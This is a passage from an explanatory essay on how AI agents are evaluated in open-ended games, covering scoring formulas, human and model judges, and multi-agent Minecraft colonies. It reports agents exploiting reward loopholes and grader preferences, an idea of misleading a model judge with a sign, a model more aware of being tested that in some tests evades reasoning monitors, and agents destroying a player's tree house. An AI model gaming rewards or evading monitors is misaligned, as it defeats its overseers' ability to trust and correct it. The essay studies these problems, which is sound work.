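| Geometric mean, floor of 0.1 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 10th percentile | 0 | 5 |

The uneven agent wins with a floor of 1 but loses by a factor of two with a floor of 0.1, even though neither agent has played any differently. The real models' results were similarly uneven, with near-zero scores in about a third of the games. If a model with an overall score of 8.5 had scored zero in 35 of the 100 games, lowering the floor from 1 to 0.1 would reduce its score to about 3.8.

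Averaging different kinds of measurement can also produce similar scores for very different win rates. In GVGAI-LLM, the overall score gives equal weight to an agent's win rate, its reward, how few steps it takes and the share of its steps that change something in the game. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.45 overall in Brainman, which it never won, and 0.51 in Butterflies, which it won 80% of the time. Li and colleagues defend equal weights as a way to avoid favouring one kind of behaviour. They also found that the four measurements don't simply duplicate one another, but this doesn't show that the share of steps that change something should count as much as the win rate.

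XLand avoids most of these choices by reporting percentiles instead of a single number. The percentiles still depend on which tasks are in the test set, because adding many easy tasks could raise an agent's median even if the agent hadn't improved.

### Does an endless supply of tasks stop gaming?

Li and colleagues expect that generating new games will help prevent overfitting, and Ying and colleagues expect the same of new human games and variants. They are right about individual tasks, since nobody can memorise a level that doesn't exist yet. But parts of each test stay the same, and developers or agents can learn those.

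| Test | What can change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| XLand | Layout, goals, other players | Controls, types of object, relations used in goals |
| AI GameStore | The game | Keyboard controls, two-minute attempts, a numerical score |
| GVGAI-LLM | Rules and levels | 2D grid, description language, scoring formula |
| Alem | Map, teamwork requirements, partners | Crafting rules, list of achievements |

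XLand's agents practised on tasks from much the same generator as the test tasks. Stooke and colleagues used percentiles to decide which agents to keep during training, so the measure of success was also a training target. Ying and colleagues keep 90 of GameStore's 100 games private, but they have published the software that makes the games. A developer could use it to produce thousands of similar games for training without needing a person to polish each one.

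Having many possible tasks does little to protect a test, because one method may solve them all. There are nearly $10^{40}$ ways to choose two 20-digit numbers to add, more than the $10^{37}$ given for XLand's two-player games, and a child who has learned column addition can solve every one. Tessera and colleagues call Alem open-ended only in the sense that it has a large, finite set of goals, which they distinguish from the endless novelty in Hughes and colleagues' definition.

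Supporters of generated tests reasonably reply that learning a broad enough generator is the capability they want to measure, rather than a form of overfitting. If a generator covered all the situations that mattered, an agent that had learned to handle everything it produced would be competent.

The reply is sound in principle, so the disagreement is about how broad existing generators are. XLand provides some evidence for the reply. In one handwritten task, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp leading to it, a situation the generator could never produce. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. Thirty minutes of further training on a new task also led to large improvements, while agents that started from scratch often learned nothing.

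Those tasks still used XLand's objects and controls, and the ramp is a single example that the researchers chose. As Luo and colleagues point out, success on held-out levels doesn't by itself show that an agent's skill transfers to other games. Even within Sokoban, the models struggled with levels from a different source, although the rules were identical. If they had learned the game rather than one generator's version of it, their performance should have dropped much less.

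The reply also doesn't justify the scoring rule, since nobody wants to measure how well an agent learns the way a test awards points. In another handwritten XLand task, an agent earned points whenever a ball was neither on the floor at the bottom of a slope nor in the agent's grip. A fourth-generation agent lifted the ball and dropped it, earning points while it fell. A fifth-generation agent threw the ball up the slope and used its body to stop the ball from rolling down.

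Agents stopped using the loophole in that case because the intended solution gave a higher reward. No entry in the NetHack Challenge could win the game, so agents kept using its loopholes. More varied tasks may make the problem worse, if van der Weij and colleagues are right that varied training favours agents that seek reward for its own sake.

Of these tests, GameStore best addresses the worry about a fixed generator, because people will keep inventing games that its makers can't foresee. However, it uses only games that work in two minutes, on a keyboard, and with a score that rises as the player makes progress. Those rules would exclude free building in Minecraft, which has no score.

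## Judging success by comparison instead of by formula

People can judge free building without a score. Most Minecraft players could tell whether a new house suits the village around it, but they would struggle to write that judgement as a formula. A rule that counted blocks would reward a solid cube, and a rule that checked whether the materials matched the neighbouring houses would accept a heap of the right materials. Researchers can instead show people two attempts and ask which is better.

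### Four tasks without a score

BASALT, a pair of Minecraft competitions in 2021 and 2022, worked this way. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that hand-written reward functions often lead to specification gaming, where an agent meets the letter of a goal but misses its intent. Their example is the CoastRunners boat that went in circles for points. BASALT therefore had four tasks with no reward function:

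- Find a cave without digging down from the surface.
- Build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it.
- Build a pen next to a village house, with at least two animals of the same kind inside.
- Build a house in the style of the village without harming the village.

Entrants got a short description of each task and recordings of people doing it. Judges read the same description, watched videos of two agents in the same world and chose the better attempt or called a draw. Any way of completing a task counted as progress, so the organisers needed few rules, and entrants asked almost no questions about them.

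*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2022 results. The table lists the two best teams, two human experts, a program that pressed random keys, and the organisers' baseline, which imitated the recordings.

| Task | Human 2 | Human 1 | GoUp | UniTeam | Baseline | Random keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 2.52 | 1.94 | 0.31 | 0.56 | −0.43 | −1.80 |
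| Waterfall | 2.42 | 1.94 | 1.21 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −1.29 |
| Pen | 2.46 | 2.52 | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.19 | −1.14 |
| House | 2.34 | 2.28 | 1.11 | 0.04 | −0.42 | −1.16 |
| Average | 2.43 | 2.17 | 0.73 | 0.13 | −0.32 | −1.35 |

These scores only compare the players with one another, so a 0 doesn't mean failure. Both people scored well above every program on every task. The programs date from 2022, so the results don't show what current agents can do.

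GoUp won largely by relying on hand-built knowledge. It used neural networks to recognise caves, animals and flat ground, and built houses with hard-coded sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors. The organisers had hoped for agents that learned from human feedback, and gave separate research prizes to encourage this. Two of the prizewinners, KABasalt and KAIROS, had worked on learning from people's preferences, but both scored slightly below the baseline on average. Milani and colleagues acknowledge that entrants in such contests can usually find a way to rank highly without meaningfully following the organisers' intent.

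*BEDD*, by Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, describes a public dataset that also came out of the competition. It has 13,928 videos of people doing the four tasks, 361 hours in all, and 3,049 comparisons by 65 judges. The judges also answered narrower questions, such as which player seemed more human. Their answers show that GoUp made waterfalls nearly as reliably as people but was worse at choosing a location and taking the picture, weaknesses that a test checking only for a waterfall would have missed.

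The narrower questions also need some care. Milani and colleagues expect the random program to do badly on all of them except which player caused the least harm, presumably because a player that achieves almost nothing also does little damage.

### How comparisons become ratings

BASALT's organisers turned the verdicts into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed for matching players in online games. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, assume that each player has a skill $s$, and that the player's performance in a match varies around it with a standard deviation of $\beta$. Whoever performs better wins. Ignoring draws, the probability that player 1 beats player 2 is

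$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{2}\,\beta}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below $x$. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both performances vary. A player whose skill is higher by exactly $\beta$ wins about 76% of the time.

Nobody can observe skill directly, so TrueSkill stores an estimate $\mu$ for each player and an uncertainty $\sigma$. The predicted probability becomes

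$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{2\beta^2+\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right).$$

Imagine two new house-building agents, Birch and Spruce. With the standard settings, both start with $\mu = 25$ and $\sigma = 8.33$, and $\beta$ is 4.17. A judge prefers Birch's house. According to the documentation of Lee's *TrueSkill* (2018), a free software version of the system, Birch's estimate rises to 29.4, Spruce's falls to 20.6 and both uncertainties shrink to 7.17. The chance that Birch wins again is then

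$$\Phi\left(\frac{8.8}{11.7}\right) \approx 77\%.$$

If the same 8.8-point gap were certain, the chance would be 93%. A single verdict can change the estimates a lot and still leave them very uncertain.

If the judge had called a draw, both estimates would have stayed at 25 and the uncertainties would have fallen to 6.46, which is lower than after a win. The software assumes by default that only 10% of matches end in a draw, so it treats a draw as good evidence that two players are similar. Judges in the 2021 competition called a draw 80% of the time. When draws are that common, a draw is much weaker evidence of similarity.

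The organisers calculated separate ratings for the four tasks. To combine them, they subtracted each task's average rating and divided by the standard deviation across entries, or by 1 if the standard deviation was less than 1. This minimum divisor prevented tiny differences between nearly identical entries from deciding the contest.

It also made the tasks count unequally. In 2021, the team KAIROS won with an average of 0.67, ahead of obsidian with 0.61, although obsidian did better on three of the four tasks. KAIROS won because it scored 2.81 for waterfalls. Without that task, it would have averaged −0.05 and obsidian 0.74. Building a house, meant to be the hardest task, had little effect on the result because all the scores for it were between −0.12 and 0.18. Shah and colleagues say that rerunning the evaluation could plausibly have changed the order of the top three.

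### What a single rating hides

TrueSkill assumes that every player has one level of skill, but judges may disagree about what makes a house good. Suppose 60% of judges care most about solid walls and always prefer Birch's houses, while the other 40% care most about style and always prefer Spruce's. Birch wins 60% of comparisons, which TrueSkill represents as a lead of about 1.5 points. It would give Birch the same lead if all the judges cared about the same things but found the houses so similar in quality that they chose Birch's only 60% of the time. When tastes differ, recruiting more judges who care about style could put Spruce ahead even if neither agent changes how it builds.

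With three agents, preferences can even run in a circle. Let Oak build the largest houses, and suppose that each of these rankings belongs to a third of the judges:

| What the judges value most | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid walls | Birch | Spruce | Oak |
| Style | Spruce | Oak | Birch |
| Size | Oak | Birch | Spruce |

Two thirds of the judges prefer Birch to Spruce, two thirds prefer Spruce to Oak, and two thirds prefer Oak to Birch. After equal numbers of comparisons, TrueSkill would give all three about the same rating and predict about even odds for every match, although the actual odds are two to one.

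Circles also make a ranking depend on who enters. If a team submits an exact copy of Spruce, Birch gets another opponent it usually beats, and Oak gets another it usually loses to. If every pair is compared equally often, Birch now wins 56% of its comparisons and Oak 44%, so Birch takes the lead.

BASALT's judgements are public, so anyone can look for circles in them, but the 17 players form 136 pairs, with fewer than six comparisons per pair on average for each task. The answers to the narrower questions are probably more useful, because they can show that one agent is better at building and another at choosing a site even when their overall ratings are equal.

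### A model as the judge

People are also slow judges. BASALT's 3,049 comparisons took them 273 hours, or more than five minutes each. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes using AI models for much of this work. MCU, short for Minecraft Universe, has 3,452 "atomic" tasks that each test one goal, such as mining stone. The researchers collected them from earlier benchmarks, the Minecraft Wiki, the game's data and brainstorming with players and language models.

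For each task, the model GPT-4o writes commands that set up the world and supply the necessary items. The software runs the commands in the game, and GPT-4o corrects any that fail. This makes tasks easy to vary. GROOT, an agent that follows video demonstrations, scored 0.85 for sleeping in a bed when the bed was in front of it on an open plain. Its score fell to 0.50 when the bed was in a house, where the agent sometimes used the wrong object or walked out.

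MCU also joins atomic tasks with "and" and "or". There are almost six million possible pairs, but many combinations are tasks that nobody would want done. One example is to find a melon and mine a lodestone, or craft a wooden pickaxe. The judge's instructions score such a task as

$$\max\left\{\frac{a+b}{2},\ c\right\},$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the scores for the three parts. An agent that makes the pickaxe perfectly gets full marks even if it ignores the melon and the lodestone. A longer task of this kind can therefore be easier than a short one.

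To judge an attempt, GPT-4o first writes criteria for six qualities, including progress on the task, efficiency and creativity. Its instructions include a sample answer for "build a house", in which progress means building four walls, a roof and a door. GPT-4o then looks at one frame for every 1.5 seconds of video and scores each quality on a five-step scale from 0 to 1.

### What the 91.5% measures

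Zheng and colleagues report that this method achieves 91.5% "alignment with human ratings". To measure this, they had 20 expert players watch pairs of videos of the same task. For each quality, the players could prefer one video, call a tie or mark both as bad. The researchers removed the ties and the cases with both marked as bad, then checked whether GPT-4o gave the higher score to the preferred video in the remaining 236 pairs.

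They measured agreement with the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of the model's picks that match people's, and recall, $R$, is the share of people's picks that the model also makes. A precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.75 give an F1 score of 0.82. The 91.5% is the unweighted average of six F1 scores, one for each quality, so it isn't the share of all human ratings that the model reproduces.

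In a separate test, people and the model each rated single videos. The results for the six qualities look rather different:

| Quality | F1 score on pairs, % | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Task progress | 84 | 0.78 |
| Control of actions | 96 | 0.76 |
| Recognising errors | 86 | 0.68 |
| Creativity | 100 | 0.63 |
| Efficiency | 92 | 0.75 |
| Use of materials | 91 | 0.70 |

Creativity has the highest agreement on pairs and the lowest correlation on single videos. The most likely explanation is that the pairs left after removing ties were the obvious ones. Some pairs also compared a human player with an agent, which probably made them even easier to judge. In BASALT, judges called 28% to 44% of comparisons a draw, depending on the task, so a judge tested only on clear cases hasn't been tested on a large share of the comparisons it would have to make.

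The F1 score also varied with the type of task. When the researchers grouped the pairs by task, it averaged 84%, with 100% for survival and exploration but only 62% for crafting, where small details on the screen matter.

Different people's ratings of the same video had a correlation of 0.83 for task progress and 0.69 for creativity, only slightly higher than GPT-4o's correlation with them. GPT-4o therefore seems a reasonable substitute for another human rater, at least on videos like these. It was far better than MineCLIP, the older model from MineDojo, which had an average F1 score of 34.6%.

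### Biases, and agents that know about the judge

Language models that compare two answers side by side can favour whichever comes first. MCU avoids this by scoring each video separately and then comparing the scores. Its reliance on GPT-4o is harder to remove. The model sets up the tasks, writes the criteria and applies them, so if it gets a rule of Minecraft wrong, the same mistake can affect all three steps.

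A judge that watches video also depends on what the agent shows. An agent that builds only the front of a house and never walks round it could appear to have finished. BASALT's house task partly guards against this by asking for a tour that shows every wall and the roof. Players can also write on signs in Minecraft, and a sign that calls the house excellent might influence a model acting as judge. MCU instructs the judge to ignore any text in the video, though the tests on human preferences don't show how well that works.

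It is harder to fake a log than to mislead a viewer with a camera angle. A log can prove that the Ender Dragon died, but it is much less useful for judging whether a house suits its village.

Nobody had trained the agents in MCU's tests to get higher scores from GPT-4o. More recent agents may behave differently, since Højmark and colleagues found that models can adapt their work to a grader's presumed preferences. A model judge's agreement with people on videos from 2024 and 2025 is therefore weak evidence that it would remain reliable when a capable agent is optimizing for its scores.

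### Does this escape the fixed metric?

Human comparison closes some loopholes. Judges would be unlikely to prefer a boat circling in a lagoon to one that finished the race. Comparison also avoids the need for crude formulas. Milani and colleagues use right mouse clicks as a rough measure of how many blocks a player has placed, and people average about 180 clicks when they build a house. But the researchers warn against training agents to raise such numbers, because an agent could click without building anything.

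Developers can still optimise for a judge's taste. Chatbot Arena also relies on people choosing between two answers, and developers have fitted their models to its voters. Taste is harder to write down than a formula, so developers have to learn it from examples, and they may learn it wrongly. In 2021, BASALT's third-placed team, NotYourRL, trained a model that predicted the better of two clips with over 80% accuracy, but using it as a reward didn't visibly improve the agent. The team had generated the preferences automatically, assuming that human clips were always better than agents' clips and later clips better than earlier ones. The model may have learned to recognise human play but not what makes a good waterfall.

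MCU's written criteria again give agents a clearer target. Requiring four walls, a roof and a door amounts to a formula in words, and an ugly box in the wrong style would satisfy it. MCU added the criteria because GPT-4o judged less well without them, but they probably also made the judge easier to game. MCU's software can also use the judge's scores as a reward for training agents, which would put the scores under much more optimization pressure than the tests did.

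The main advantage of judges is that organisers can correct them. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the original proposal, points out that human feedback can change as people understand a task better. If agents started building only the fronts of houses, organisers could show judges an example and ask them to look for others like it, without defining a house.

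Judging by comparison doesn't solve the problem of a fixed set of tasks, however. GoUp could write its house-building routines because it knew months in advance that the task would be to build a house. Judges really did prefer the results, so the routines weren't a trick, but they would be useless if the next task were to build a bridge. Comparison makes it harder to score well with bad work, but a test also needs new tasks if it is to penalize systems that can do only what they were built for.

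### Cost, repeatability and drift

A formula costs almost nothing to apply, whereas BASALT's organisers spent just under $15,000 on judging in 2022, or nearly $5 per usable comparison. If one of two agents wins 60% of clear verdicts, it takes nearly 100 such verdicts to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that this isn't luck. If 44% of comparisons end in a draw, judges have to make about 170 comparisons, which would take around 15 hours and cost over $800. In a 30-sample trial, MCU's automatic judge was 8.1 times cheaper and 4.8 times faster than people.

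A formula also gives the same answer every time, whereas human judges are inconsistent and their standards can drift between evaluations. The share of draws in BASALT fell from 80% in 2021 to between 28% and 44% in 2022. The agents had improved, but the organisers had also replaced a small group of contractors with online workers who had to pass a Minecraft quiz and justify their choices. Milani and colleagues accept that the change of judges may explain the difference. A model judge is more repeatable as long as researchers can keep using the same version, but switching to a newer one creates the same problem as changing human judges.

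Ratings depend on who else took part, so GoUp's score of 0.73 in 2022 doesn't mean that it was better than KAIROS, which scored 0.67 in 2021. Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping some old agents in every comparison. The BASALT dataset includes videos of 17 players, so researchers can compare a new agent with them without repeating the old judgements.

But those videos were recorded in particular worlds, and a fair comparison has to put the new agent in the same ones. Milani and colleagues have published the numbers that generate those worlds, so a developer could train an agent in them before the test. Running the old agents again in new worlds would prevent this, and several teams have released their code, but people would then have to judge all the new videos.

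## What agents do when no task is set

BASALT's judges compared attempts at four tasks that the organisers had chosen. Researchers can instead set no task, or one so vague that the agents have to decide what it means, and then study what the agents do. This leaves no scoring rule for developers or agents to exploit, but researchers then have thousands of actions and messages and no agreed way to interpret them.

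### Voyager and the count of new items

In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 choose its own tasks in Minecraft, with the overall goal of "discovering as many diverse things as possible." Before each choice, GPT-4 received a description of the player's condition, belongings and surroundings, and lists of completed and failed tasks. It was then supposed to propose a task that was new but not too hard.

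GPT-4 wrote a program for each task, and Voyager ran it and returned any errors. A second copy of GPT-4 judged whether the program had worked and, if not, suggested a fix. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moved on to another task. It saved successful programs in a library of skills and retrieved the five most relevant for each new task, so later programs could build on earlier ones.

The second GPT-4 checked whether each task had been completed, because the tasks weren't known in advance and nobody could write checks for them. It made some mistakes, such as not recognising spider string as evidence that the player had killed a spider. The first GPT-4, which set the tasks, also made mistakes, sometimes asking for a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game.

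Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with other agents by counting the different items each one obtained. Voyager obtained 63 in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the others. When the researchers had Voyager's tasks chosen at random instead, the count fell by 93%, which is good evidence that choosing tasks in a sensible order matters.

But the count of items is also a fixed metric, and it favours players who collect many kinds of item. A player who spent the whole session building a cathedral from one kind of stone would score almost nothing. Voyager's goals also matched the metric partly by design. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a later project based on Voyager, notes that the prompt for choosing tasks focuses on collecting resources, from wood to diamond.

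### Roles, taxes and religion among many agents

*Project Sid* (2024), a report by the company Altera, extended this kind of study to societies of agents. In one experiment, 30 agents with identical personalities spent 20 minutes in a village. Their shared goal was to survive and "create an efficient Minecraft Village", and each wrote itself a new social goal every five to ten seconds. Afterwards, GPT-4o assigned each agent a role, such as farmer, miner or guard, based on its recent goals.

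The agents took on different roles and mostly kept them. Their actions fit their roles, with guards crafting fences and artists picking flowers. When Altera removed the software module that let agents track one another's intentions, the roles became more alike and no longer lasted. This suggests that the agents were dividing the work in response to one another.

Altera's setup partly determined the agents' roles, though. Altera had put the locations of a farm, a pasture and some minerals into every agent's memory, which made farming and mining obvious choices. When it changed the shared goal to creating a martial society, some agents became scouts and strategists.

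In another experiment, Altera gave 25 agents a law requiring them to pay 20% of their belongings in tax, and let them vote on changes after ten minutes. Three more agents campaigned for or against taxation. Before the vote, agents paid about 20%. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the required tax fell to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell to 9%. When Altera collected the agents' views but kept the law as it was, payments stayed the same, so the agents were responding to the law and not just to the campaign. But Altera had written the first law and the voting system, so the result shows that agents can use institutions, which is easier than inventing them. Altera says in its report that agents trained on human knowledge can't show how institutions such as democracy emerge from nothing.

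The evidence on religion is weaker. Altera placed 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster, in a world of 500 agents and gave them a strong motivation to convert others. The researchers counted an agent as a direct convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it said only "Pasta" or "Spaghetti". An agent that said it didn't believe in the Spaghetti Monster would therefore count as a convert. *Project Sid* reports that the religion spread steadily for two hours, but agents could move up this scale and never down, so the total number of converts couldn't have fallen even if agents had soon stopped talking about the religion.

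### Fifty agents and a thriving civilization

*Agents in Games* (Y Combinator, 2026) describes an experiment with a much vaguer goal. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, and the company Olam Labs put 50 copies of GPT-6.1 Sol into a Minecraft survival world for three hours and told them to "Build a thriving civilization." The agents could send private messages, look one another up in a directory and share files on a common computer.

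The agents spent the first 90 seconds cutting down almost every tree within reach. Ada, the agent listed first in the directory, became the leader in practice. She wrote a plan for the settlement, and others asked her for approval.

Then night fell and monsters appeared. A zombie chased and killed Rafe, who had been mining coal. Vera killed a zombie and a skeleton, turned the skeleton's bone into fertiliser and took it to the farm, where a spider killed her. The agents died 22 times in the first 20 minutes and 12 times in the remaining two hours and 40 minutes, about a fifteenth of the earlier rate.

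The agents became much more cautious. They gave up many of their ambitious projects and spent the later nights crowded into shelters. Food was short, so an agent called Ines kept a ration list and approved requests, including one for a single cooked cod. After the third night, Ada told the others to stop optional building and distant scouting, and to "idle in lit closed shelters" until they received short tasks. The agents sent about 5,900 messages in total, or one per agent every minute and a half.

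Y Combinator points out that agents lost only the equipment they were carrying when they died. In the ordinary game, a player who dies also comes back with full health and a full stomach, so dying could even have helped a starving agent with few belongings.

The agents may have had reasons other than fear of death for acting as they did. Ada's memo gave hunger as the reason for stopping work, and agents with little food had good reason to avoid long trips. The agents' computer also added a line to a shared death log each time one of them died, which may have made death seem more important than it was. Or the model may have drawn on stories in which settlers avoid dying. Y Combinator could distinguish between some of these explanations by running the colony again with plenty of food, or without the log.

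### What one run can support

Like the dragon run, the colony shows what agents can do but not how often they would do it. Fifty copies of GPT-6.1 Sol, with this software, can set up a rationing system with written rules without being asked. The number of agents adds little evidence about how often this would happen, because they were copies of one model, shared a world and read one another's messages. If Ada had told everyone to keep exploring, many of them might have behaved differently at once.

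It is even harder to establish causes. Y Combinator says that the hierarchy followed the order of the directory. This is plausible, since the first agent in the list would have led only 2% of the time if every agent had been equally likely to lead. But Ada is also first alphabetically among the names in the published notes, and an observer could have seen a pattern just as easily if the leader had been the agent that spoke first or found the best shelter. A simple test would be to shuffle the directory before each of two new runs. If the first-listed agent led in both, luck would be a poor explanation, since that would happen by chance only once in 2,500 pairs of runs.

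Comparing models also requires more than one run of each. Fortune (2026) reports on a 15-day experiment in which different models populated separate simulated worlds. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept order and all survived, while those running on Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 crimes. Agents running on GPT-5-mini committed only two, but their world lasted just seven days. Differences this large are probably due partly to the models, but without repeat runs there is no way to tell how much two worlds with the same model would have differed.

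Claude's agents voted in favor 98% of the time across 58 proposals. An observer could describe this as a harmonious society or as one where nobody was willing to disagree.

### Turning a record into numbers

Researchers can make such descriptions more precise by counting. Suppose a researcher watches ten agents for four hours and notes each one's main activity in each hour:

| Activity | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
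|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting trees | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mining | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Farming | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Keeping a ration list | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Waiting in a shelter | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

*Project Sid* measured the diversity of roles by their entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of agents in role $i$. Entropy is 0 if everyone does the same thing and rises as agents spread more evenly over more activities. For the first hour of the invented log, it is

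$$H = 0.5(1) + 0.3(1.74) + 0.2(2.32) \approx 1.49 \text{ bits}.$$

The colony's measured diversity rises to 2.17 in the second and third hours, then falls to 1.57 in the fourth. It ends slightly higher than it started, even though most of the colony's members are sitting in a shelter at the end.

Entropy also depends on how the researcher labels the roles. Calling two of the five tree-cutters "foresters" would raise the first hour's figure to 1.97, even though the agents' behavior hadn't changed. Entropy doesn't measure whether agents keep their roles either, so a village where everyone swapped jobs each minute could score as high as one where everyone kept the same job for life. Altera therefore also had to check whether roles lasted.

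Artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in computer simulations, has a measure that does include persistence. In the early 1990s, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed giving each component of an evolving system, such as a gene, a counter that increases as long as the component is in use. If $\Delta_i(k)$ is the use of component $i$ at time $k$, its activity at time $t$ is

$$a_i(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \Delta_i(k)$$

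while it remains in use, and 0 once it has disappeared. The idea is that a useless mutation usually dies out soon, so one that builds up a high count has probably been useful.

Some useless components last by luck, so the researchers compare the system with a "neutral shadow", a copy in which chance decides which organisms reproduce. Components count as significant only if their activity exceeds the level in the shadow. If new components keep passing that threshold, evolution is still producing useful ones. In 1998, Bedau, Emile Snyder and Packard found this pattern in the fossil record but not in the artificial-life models they examined.

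In the invented log, four activities survive to the fourth hour: mining (with a count of 9), farming (10), the ration list (3) and waiting in a shelter (10). If no count in the shadow rose above 7, mining and farming would have passed that threshold in the third hour, and only waiting would pass it for the first time in the fourth. The ration list might control what everyone eats, but its count is low because only one agent keeps it.

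The measure is also harder to justify for language models than for genes. A habit may last because it helps the colony or because the model learned it in training. A proper shadow would need agents that pick up habits from one another at random, and it isn't clear how to build one when all the agents start with the same habits.

A third method is to code the transcripts, which means defining categories of behaviour and labelling each part of the record. Researchers then check whether two coders agree more often than they would by chance, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

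$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two coders each label 90% of actions "cautious", they will agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 84% gives a kappa of only 0.11.

CrucibleBench's *Old worlds for new agents* tested 13 models in a text-based world whose characters remember how players treat them, and collected 650 transcripts. A language model classified dialogue for some of the scores, and its overall kappa with an independent judge was 0.04. Agreement ranged from 21.7% for one player model to 84.8% for another. Without the scores that depended on this classifier, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from third to ninth and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from fourth to first.

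CrucibleBench also detected some failures directly from the game's log. For example, it counted a model as stuck in a loop if the model spoke to one character at least eight times in a run. This happened in 14% to 66% of runs, depending on the frontier model. Anyone can check such a count, but the rule would also flag a long, productive conversation.

Logs are a better basis for coding agents' behavior than the agents' own notes. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how an agent may fill a gap in its memory with an invented detail that later agents treat as fact. Ada seems to have anticipated a version of this problem, since her memo told Ines to confirm that agents had eaten before marking their food as served. A researcher who read only the ration list could still mistake a planned meal for one the agents had eaten.

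People's behaviour would be a useful comparison for all these measures. In *PLAICraft*, He, Weilbach and colleagues (2025) released 5,525 hours of recordings of 232 people playing Minecraft together with no assigned task. Players often formed teams spontaneously and were more wary of other teams, and some stole or destroyed property. They still had an incentive to be sociable, because a language model assessed their conversations and the project rewarded sociable players with extra time to play alone.

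### Conduct in games as evidence of values

People who work on AI safety have discussed online a proposal to use open games to test whether AI systems understand the spirit of a request. The discussion began with reports of language models playing Minecraft badly. When asked for wood, one model chopped down the player's tree house. Another, asked to keep a player safe, tried to wall the player in. One difficulty for the proposal is that people who stole from other players in Minecraft may be honest elsewhere.

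Minecraft suits such a test because it has no clear way to win. An agent could be very good at gathering gold and still ruin the game for everyone else on the server, whereas in chess it is hard to say what a skilled but inconsiderate program would do differently from a considerate one.

Under the proposal, researchers would take a model already trained to be helpful in other settings and teach it Minecraft using only objective goals, such as filling a chest with gold. They would never show it examples of considerate play. People would then play alongside it. If the model left their tree houses alone and the game was still fun, its training in consideration would have carried over to a new situation.

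One objection is that the situation isn't very new, because models' training data includes plenty of accounts of good and bad behaviour in Minecraft. Another is that games have their own morals. Friends may enjoy blowing up one another's houses, and a model that recognizes it is in a game may reasonably behave by the game's standards. The harness can also create false evidence of bad values. Many Minecraft agents can use a command that finds and collects wood without the agent looking at it first, so an agent may destroy a tree house it never saw.

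Supporters can reply that bad results would still be informative, since a model that ignores people's obvious wishes in a familiar game seems unlikely to do better in an unfamiliar setting. The argument is reasonable if the researchers have established that the model knew about the tree house and that the players didn't want a prank. Good results are weaker evidence, because a model could have learned the etiquette of Minecraft without learning to respect people's wishes in general. It could also be behaving well because it suspects a test.

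### Agents that know somebody is watching

According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), one of the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Researchers at OpenAI use the broader term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move within it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measured verbalised metagaming, in which a model mentions in its written reasoning how someone will grade or reward it.

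Counting such remarks can't detect a model that has the same thought without writing it down. Mowshowitz says that GPT-6 Astra was already aware of being tested, sometimes silently, and expects that future versions will always be aware unless OpenAI changes course. A comparison of two models can't establish nearly that much, but the worry behind these claims is sound. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of behavioural tests on models.

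Setting no task may reduce this problem because it removes the most obvious sign of a test, but the experimenters are still watching. Fifty agents told to build a civilization in a game could easily guess that they are in an experiment, and a model that tends to please its grader could try to work out what the experimenters hope to see. Its training data may also include accounts of earlier experiments. An agent that has learned about Project Sid's taxes and elections might set up a government because that is what agents do in such studies.

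None of this shows that Y Combinator's agents were performing, and the three hours they spent rationing fish suggests they weren't trying to impress anyone. But these concerns do limit what good behaviour in an open world can prove. OpenAI similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Stories against scores

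The most serious objection to evaluation by observation is that a long record contains so many events that observers can find almost any story they are looking for. Slashdot describes a promotional video for Project Sid in which the most active trader was a priest, because he was "bribing" townsfolk to convert. A log can show that a priest handed out goods and talked about religion. Calling this bribery adds a motive, and it makes a better story than calling it generosity or an odd habit of the model.

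Observers may also see patterns that arose by chance. If an observer looks for 20 independent patterns, each with a 5% probability of appearing by chance, the probability of finding at least one is 64%. Observers of open worlds rarely record how many patterns they considered, so readers can't correct for this.

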